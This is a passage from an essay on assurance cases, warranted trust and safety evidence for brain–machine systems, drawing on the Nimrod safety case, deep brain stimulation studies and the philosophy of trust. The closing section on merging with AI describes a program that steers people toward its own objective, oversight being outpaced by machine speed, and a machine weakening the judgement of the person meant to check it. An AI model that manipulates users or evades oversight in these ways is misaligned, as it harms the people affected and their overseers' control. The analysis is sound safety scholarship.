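The review found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". It also found a weak step in the argument, the claim that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited an outage in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike unintentionally crashed about 8.5 million computers.

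The separate lists from step 1 can also give a rough estimate of how many defeaters the reviewers have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defeaters and another finds 10, with six on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defeaters, so the second reviewer's 10 are probably about half of all there are, which suggests a total of 20. Between them they have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because reviewers with similar training tend to notice the same things.

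This is more informative than the share of known defeaters that the writer has resolved, a measure that *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes. That share leaves out any defeaters that nobody has thought of, so a writer who has resolved 18 out of 20 may still have missed others.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had an assurance case about safety, usually called a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister commissioned by the British government to investigate, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and found that it missed the main dangers. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he concluded that a careful safety case would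 have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote it with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Involving an independent party is therefore not enough unless that party also searches for evidence that would defeat the case.

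Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because even if a fault would destroy one aircraft every 30 years on average, the fleet has a 37% chance of going 30 years without such a loss. The conditions had also changed. Haddon-Cave later described the chain of causes in a speech, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. The fleet was ageing, its retirement date kept moving back, and the air force had been using it more heavily since the late 1990s. Much of the 30-year record therefore came from younger aircraft that were used less heavily, just as an implant's first-year results come from newer electrodes and a user with fresher habits.

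In another speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety". The faults he listed in military safety cases included excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people operating the equipment, and audits that checked only whether staff had followed the process. His review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name would change little by itself, but it would at least remind writers to look for danger.

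### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Critics argue that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as supporting what one already believes. The writer sets out to show that the system is safe, usually works for the company that wants to sell it, and chooses which evidence to include. The Nimrod case fits this criticism well. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) accept that the concern is valid in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*.

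Defenders reply that Assurance 2.0 counters the bias by making the search for defeaters part of the work. A separate team can write a countercase, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Barrett and colleagues followed the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's suggestion that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. Defenders can also say that the Nimrod team misused the method. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen's statement, from an inquiry into a British rail crash, that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

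This reply is reasonable, but evidence from outcomes would make it more convincing. If defenders attribute every bad case to poor execution, no accident can count against the method. A biased writer can also list weak defeaters and resolve them all. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records make it easier to project false confidence in this way.

The available studies mostly examine how people write, judge and review cases, and do not compare accident rates with and without them. The review of DeepMind's argument shows that outsiders can find important gaps, but it covers one case, and Bloomfield helped to design both the review and the method it used, Assurance 2.0. The result for one part of that method was mixed, since the two reviewers who formally weighed the evidence found the process valuable but the results "not directly useful". When Bloomfield and Rushby introduced Assurance 2.0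 in 2020, they reported "some success" in training engineers and said they planned to evaluate it in industry.

Regulators could start testing assurance cases by requiring each to include a prediction that the following year could prove wrong. Suppose 40 makers each claim to be 95% confident that their next year will pass without a serious harm. If that confidence is justified and the cases are independent, about two of the predictions should fail. Six or more would fail by chance less than 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the cases had made people overconfident.

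## Deciding when trust is warranted without proof

Someone who approves a system after reading its assurance case still relies on things they haven't checked. They may not have seen the original trial records or tested the brakes themselves, and nobody can yet observe what today's users will be like in year ten. They therefore have to trust the machine or the people who built and inspected it. Warranted trust is reliance justified by evidence about the machine or those people, as distinct from a feeling of confidence.

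### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance. On her account, to trust someone is to accept that they could harm you while expecting their goodwill to prevent it. She illustrates the difference with Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they depended on his routine and not on his goodwill.

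Baier also describes trust as a relation with three parts, in which one person trusts another with something the first cares about. The trusted person has limited discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has broken the parents' trust, even if she meant well. A man with a speech implant might trust its maker to repair the implant but not trust it with recordings of his conversations, so asking what he trusts the company with is more useful than asking whether he trusts it.

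A decoder has no goodwill, so trust in Baier's sense can apply only to the people responsible for it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust more broadly, as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour and can occur without trust. Someone who doubts their implant may use it anyway because they have no other way to speak.

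Trustworthiness is a property of the machine or person relied on and does not depend on how anyone feels about them. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what a machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

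### Why a user's confidence is weak evidence of safety

Suppose one implant seriously harms 1 user in 1,000 each year and another harms 1 in 100. After five years, 99.5% of the first implant's users and 95% of the second's will have had no serious harm. Nearly everyone in both groups has the same good experience, so a satisfied user's confidence hardly helps to tell the two implants apart. One user's five safe years score only 0.02 on the measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby describe.

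Confidence can also come from sources unrelated to performance. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of a machine's purpose started with high faith in it. In another, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this.

Questionnaires about trust don't reliably predict how well people supervise a machine. Lee and See cite a study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for the others. A maker that wants to know whether users will notice a fault has to introduce one and observe how they respond.

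A loss of confidence deserves more attention, because the user may have noticed a fault before any alarm goes off, and a false report wastes only the time it takes to check.

### Track records and understanding

A track record is the most direct reason to trust a system, but it provides little evidence about rare or slow harms. It no longer justifies trust once the users, the conditions or the version of the machine change in a way that matters.

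Understanding how a system works can help predict its behaviour in untested situations. An engineer who knows a wheelchair's stopping rule can calculate what will happen at a speed the chair has never reached. But this understanding covers only the parts the engineer can explain, and it becomes unreliable when an assumption fails, for instance because the ramp is wet. The engineer also can't use it to predict how the user's habits will change.

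Users can have their own practical understanding of a system, which automation may take away. Lee and See quote a boiler operator who used to judge how the boiler was running from its sounds, smells and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computerisation cut him off from these cues. A decoder that silently corrects for drift could deprive its user of similar cues.

Lee and See cite evidence that trust based on several grounds is more stable than trust based on one. Their evidence is about how long trust lasts rather than whether it is justified, but an assessor should also prefer several grounds, provided they don't all depend on the same assumption.

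### Can a reliable process justify trust without transparency?

Nobody can follow every step by which a learned decoder turns brain signals into words. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people can still be justified in believing the results of such a process. They wrote about computer simulations but think much of the argument extends to other uses of computers, if there are suitable ways to show reliability.

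The argument starts from Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next one will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

On the standard version of this theory, the drinker doesn't need any reason to think the machine reliable either. Durán and Formanek add that requirement. A researcher may accept a simulation's result without checking each calculation, but must be able to give reasons for trusting the method. They call this view computational reliabilism, and they describe four sources of such reasons:

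- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with the real world.
- Robustness analysis checks whether different models give the same result. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, built in different ways, agreed closely on its timing, although one had 5–10% more of the population affected.
- A history of successes and failures shows how well similar techniques have worked.
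- Expert judgement helps to choose the assumptions and to recognise implausible results, but is a rather weak source by itself.

People rely on many useful things without fully understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they had good reasons to. An assessor who insisted on understanding every step of a decoder would have to reject all learned decoders, including those with excellent results.

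Durán and Formanek concede that they can't say where the chain of reliable processes ends, since each check needs its own justification. They also acknowledge that a method that has worked well in one field may be unreliable in another.

For systems that join a person and a machine, it is also unclear what counts as the process. Casey Harrell's speech decoder, for example, was not consistently as accurate in free conversation as on prompted sentences, so whether the process is reliable depends on which of these uses we count as part of it. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It is especially difficult for a decoder that adapts to its user, because the combination of person and decoder whose reliability will matter in year ten doesn't exist yet.

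A process can also be right almost every time and still be unsafe. If a decoder gets 99.9% of sentences right and its user produces 300 a day, the user has good reason to believe any particular sentence is correct. But the decoder will get one wrong about every three days, and eventually that might be a sentence agreeing to an operation.

Agreement between models may not help much to predict the person's behaviour, either. Two simulations of a user could make the same prediction for year ten only because both hold the user's learning rate constant.

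A defender of computational reliabilism could answer with a narrower claim, that the decoder might be reliable enough for this user, in ordinary conversation, until the next quarterly test. That argument works, but it supports trust for only three months at a time and doesn't justify a ten-year forecast.

### Licences, inspectors, insurers and consent

Most people who trust an engineer know nothing about that engineer's work. They trust the education and regulation behind the role, as Lee and See point out. Such institutions could also support trust in a system that joins a person and a machine, but each provides a different kind of evidence.

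A licence shows that someone met a standard on the day of the test. Supervised practice adds evidence from real work, with an expert ready to step in. Neither shows how the person would handle situations that didn't arise, and skill can fade afterwards. Durán and Formanek quote the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who write that "expertise can be lost if time is spent away from the group". Pilots therefore have to keep flying and pass regular checks.

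A licence for the brain-controlled wheelchair would have to cover a particular person using a particular decoder design. It might first allow journeys with a carer walking alongside, then short journeys alone. A new decoder design or a marked change in the user's health would end the licence.

An independent inspection means that someone with less to gain has looked for faults, but its value depends on what the inspectors can see and how hard they look. The Nimrod safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser. If inspections are yearly, a harmful change that begins at a random time will also continue for six months on average before an inspection has a chance to find it.

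Liability gives the maker a financial reason to be careful. Baier mentions a shopkeeper whose concern for profits leads him to protect the food on his shelves from poisoners. His customers can rely on that motive even if they don't trust him. A maker's financial motive is less dependable when harm is hard to trace or when the company expects to close before claims arrive.

An insurer's price can also provide some evidence of risk. Suppose a serious injury costs £2 million and the insurer charges £500 per user-year. Ignoring its other costs and income, the insurer loses money if the rate of successful claims is above 1 per 4,000 user-years. But the price reflects only harms that lead to claims, and few people are likely to sue over a gradual loss of skill. For a new implant, the insurer may have little more data than anyone else. The price is also a forecast for only the period of the policy,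 so the price of a one-year policy is not evidence about year ten.

Informed consent shows that someone accepts a risk, not that the risk is small. It can justify exposing a volunteer to an uncertain danger if the volunteer understands the uncertainty and can refuse. But a volunteer's consent doesn't make it fair to endanger other people. The woman whom the Uber test car killed in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a test. Consent also needs renewing when the risks change, so a user who agreed to a fixed decoder has not agreed to one that keeps learning.

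Baier proposes a test of whether a trust relationship is morally decent, and it also helps with consent. The trust should survive each side knowing what the other relies on. Suppose an implant company expects users to accept worse support because they can't speak without its device. If users found out, their trust would probably collapse. If the company instead relies on the device being useful, and users rely on the staff's professional pride, knowing this would not damage the trust between them.

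A device can pass the test and still be unsafe, but a failure is a warning, because a company that depends on its users' ignorance has a reason to hide faults. Baier adds that examining even healthy trust can damage it, and suggests that it may be wiser to apply the test only where some distrust already exists. Waiting for distrust seems too risky for a device that someone can't easily stop using.

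### The comparison with trusting people

Baier observes that people trust pilots, drivers and doctors with their bodily safety with "scarcely any sense of recklessness". Nobody has proved that a newly qualified surgeon will still be safe in 20 years. It can therefore seem inconsistent to require more proof for an implant user and a decoder than for a surgeon.

This is a good argument against demanding proof before any use. But a great deal of evidence supports trust in surgeons. People are similar enough that experience with earlier surgeons helps predict how the next one will behave. Surgeons also tire, hesitate and feel afraid in ways their colleagues recognise, and they work among people who can stop them. Hospitals and regulators have had generations to learn what usually goes wrong.

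A machine may change the features that make this experience relevant. A driver in a Level 2 car still wants to avoid a crash, but may no longer watch the road closely enough to avoid one. The driver's ordinary licence is evidence that they can drive, but not that they can supervise automation for hours. Lee and See warn that trust based on someone's category can fail in abnormal situations, or when the category is wrong.

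Machines can also make errors happen together. Suppose 10,000 people each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm in a year. About ten will be harmed each year, and almost never more than 25. If they all use the same program, the same average could come from a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that harms everyone. Nearly every year would then pass without harm, and the record would look better than in the first case until the fault harmed all 10,000 people at once. Human professionals mostly make mistakes separately, so experience with them does little to prepare us for this.

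Defenders of the comparison with ordinary people can reply that people already use things that alter them. Some drivers are allowed to drive only with glasses, and doctors tell patients not to drive until they know how a new medicine affects them. In both cases, the affected ability is known and can be tested. The same approach would suit many machines. An assessor could list the human features that a safety claim depends on, such as attention, reaction time and awareness of one's own limits, and measure them in people who have used the machine for years. The comparison then supports trust only as far as those features have stayed the same.

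### Deep brain stimulation and the person who judges it

Awareness of one's own limits is particularly important, because a user without it can't reliably report how well a device is working. Some patients with deep brain stimulation seem to have lacked this awareness. For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 people in Australia who had received the stimulation for Parkinson's disease one to six years earlier.

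One woman developed mania and attempted suicide, and said her family grieved for the person she used to be. Another felt so strong after surgery that she tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc in her back and spent two months in a wheelchair. After staff turned up her stimulation, a third set off on foot to reach her husband, who was days' walk away. Other patients felt unchanged, or felt the treatment had restored who they were.

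Of the 13 patients who had felt that the disease intruded on their lives, eight reported some estrangement from themselves after surgery, and the accounts of the other five were too unclear to classify. None of the remaining four patients reported estrangement. Gilbert and colleagues call this a strong correlation, but if a patient's view of the illness made no difference, all eight would still have come from the group of 13 about 5% of the time.

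The interviews took place after surgery, so there was no baseline. They show that such experiences occur but not how common they are or what causes them. Gilbert and colleagues argue that stimulation alone does not directly cause the estrangement.

Gilbert later became a leading critic of stronger claims about personality change. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* reports that a review he wrote with two colleagues found that only 21 of 64 papers had identified such changes, and judged that eight of these provided significant evidence. Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen warn in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, a reply to critics, that unsupported claims could frighten patients into delaying or refusing treatment, and that researchers who make such claims bear great responsibility for this.

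Better trials would help show whether deep brain stimulation changes personality, but may not settle the question. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials among the limitations of the research. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), researchers assessed 29 patients before surgery and again 18 to 24 months after stimulation. This gave them a baseline, but Parkinson's gets worse over time and could itself have changed the patients during those months.

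Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, suggest that the trials Gilbert's team wants may not show whether stimulation directly causes the changes. For example, stimulation could affect someone's mood by acting on the brain, or a sudden recovery could upset a marriage that had adapted to illness. The distinction matters to a scientist studying the brain, but someone judging whether the treatment is safe should count both kinds of effect, since patients will experience both.

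Part of the dispute is about what "personality" means. *Becoming more oneself?* discusses a definition that includes sensory and motor processes, under which any treatment of movement would change personality. The desired result also depends on the illness. According to *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, a change that counts as a side effect in a movement disorder may be part of recovery from obsessive–compulsive disorder. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) mentions particular changes, such as hypersexuality and apathy. An assessor can avoid much of the difficulty by asking about changes this specific and whether the patient welcomes them.

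A patient's rating of a device may depend on how the device has affected their mind. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers interviewed raised unwanted effects on personality and identity. These are particularly hard to manage when patients don't recognise that their mental state is harming them. A patient may rate a stimulator nine out of ten because it controls their tremor, or because it has lifted their mood and they would rate almost anything highly. A program that learned from such ratings could make matters worse by finding settings that please the patient without improving their health.

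Other evidence can help. Before surgery, patients could write down which changes they would welcome, which they would fear, and who they would want to raise concerns. Later, doctors could ask for the patient's view at more than one safe setting and compare it with relatives' observations and with facts such as debts or accidents. None of this evidence should automatically decide the matter, because the patient wrote the earlier statement before experiencing the treatment, and relatives may have interests of their own.

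Patients don't always lose this awareness. The woman who set off to walk to her husband said she had known she wasn't herself. She also knew someone had turned up the stimulation that day, so she knew the problem was fixable. A change that builds up over five years would be much harder to recognise, because there would be no single day on which the person felt different.

### Would merging with machines make AI safer?

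Some people hope that closer links between brains and machines will help keep advanced AI safe. Elon Musk, a founder of Neuralink, has promoted brain implants partly as a way for people to keep up with AI. The reasoning is that a separate AI might pursue aims that conflict with people's and act too fast for them to supervise. If people were part of the system, its interests would include theirs, and a faster connection would let them follow what it was doing.

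A person who would suffer from a bad decision has a reason to prevent it, and a person in the loop may notice harms that a program cannot represent. Driverless cars show that removing the person can make a system easier to predict, but this works best when engineers can specify the task and measure the results.

The argument about speed is weaker. Suppose a program produces 6,000 words a minute and a person can check 250, or about 4% of them. An implant that made the person ten times faster would raise this to about 40%. If the program then became ten times faster too, the share would fall back to 4%. Limiting the program's speed would keep the benefit, but it would also help people without implants.

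The argument about interests assumes that the person would direct the combined system. But in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment, a program steered people to the outcome that best met its objective, without overriding them. A closer connection could make such steering easier, because it would give a program more information about a person's reactions and possibly more ways to influence that person.

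A person and machine together can be unpredictable even when the person is predictable, as the cursor example showed. People also learn to predict one another from experience with people who have ordinary speed, reach and awareness of their limits. Merging with a machine is meant to change at least speed and reach.

Merging a person with a machine could also remove a useful separation. The wheelchair's braking monitor provides protection because the decoder can't alter it, and a human supervisor outside the system has some of the same independence. A person whose mood or judgement the machine can affect is a poor choice as the only check on it.

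A fair test would compare three arrangements on the same tasks: the program alone, the program with a separate supervisor, and the program closely coupled to a user. Researchers could insert harmless faults, let the users and supervisors gain months of experience, and then repeat the test. If the coupled pairs caught more faults and kept doing so, that would be evidence for merging in similar tasks. Until then, anyone proposing a merged system should have to meet the same standard as the maker of any other human–machine system. That standard is harder to meet for a merged system because the people best placed to report a problem may be the ones the system has changed.
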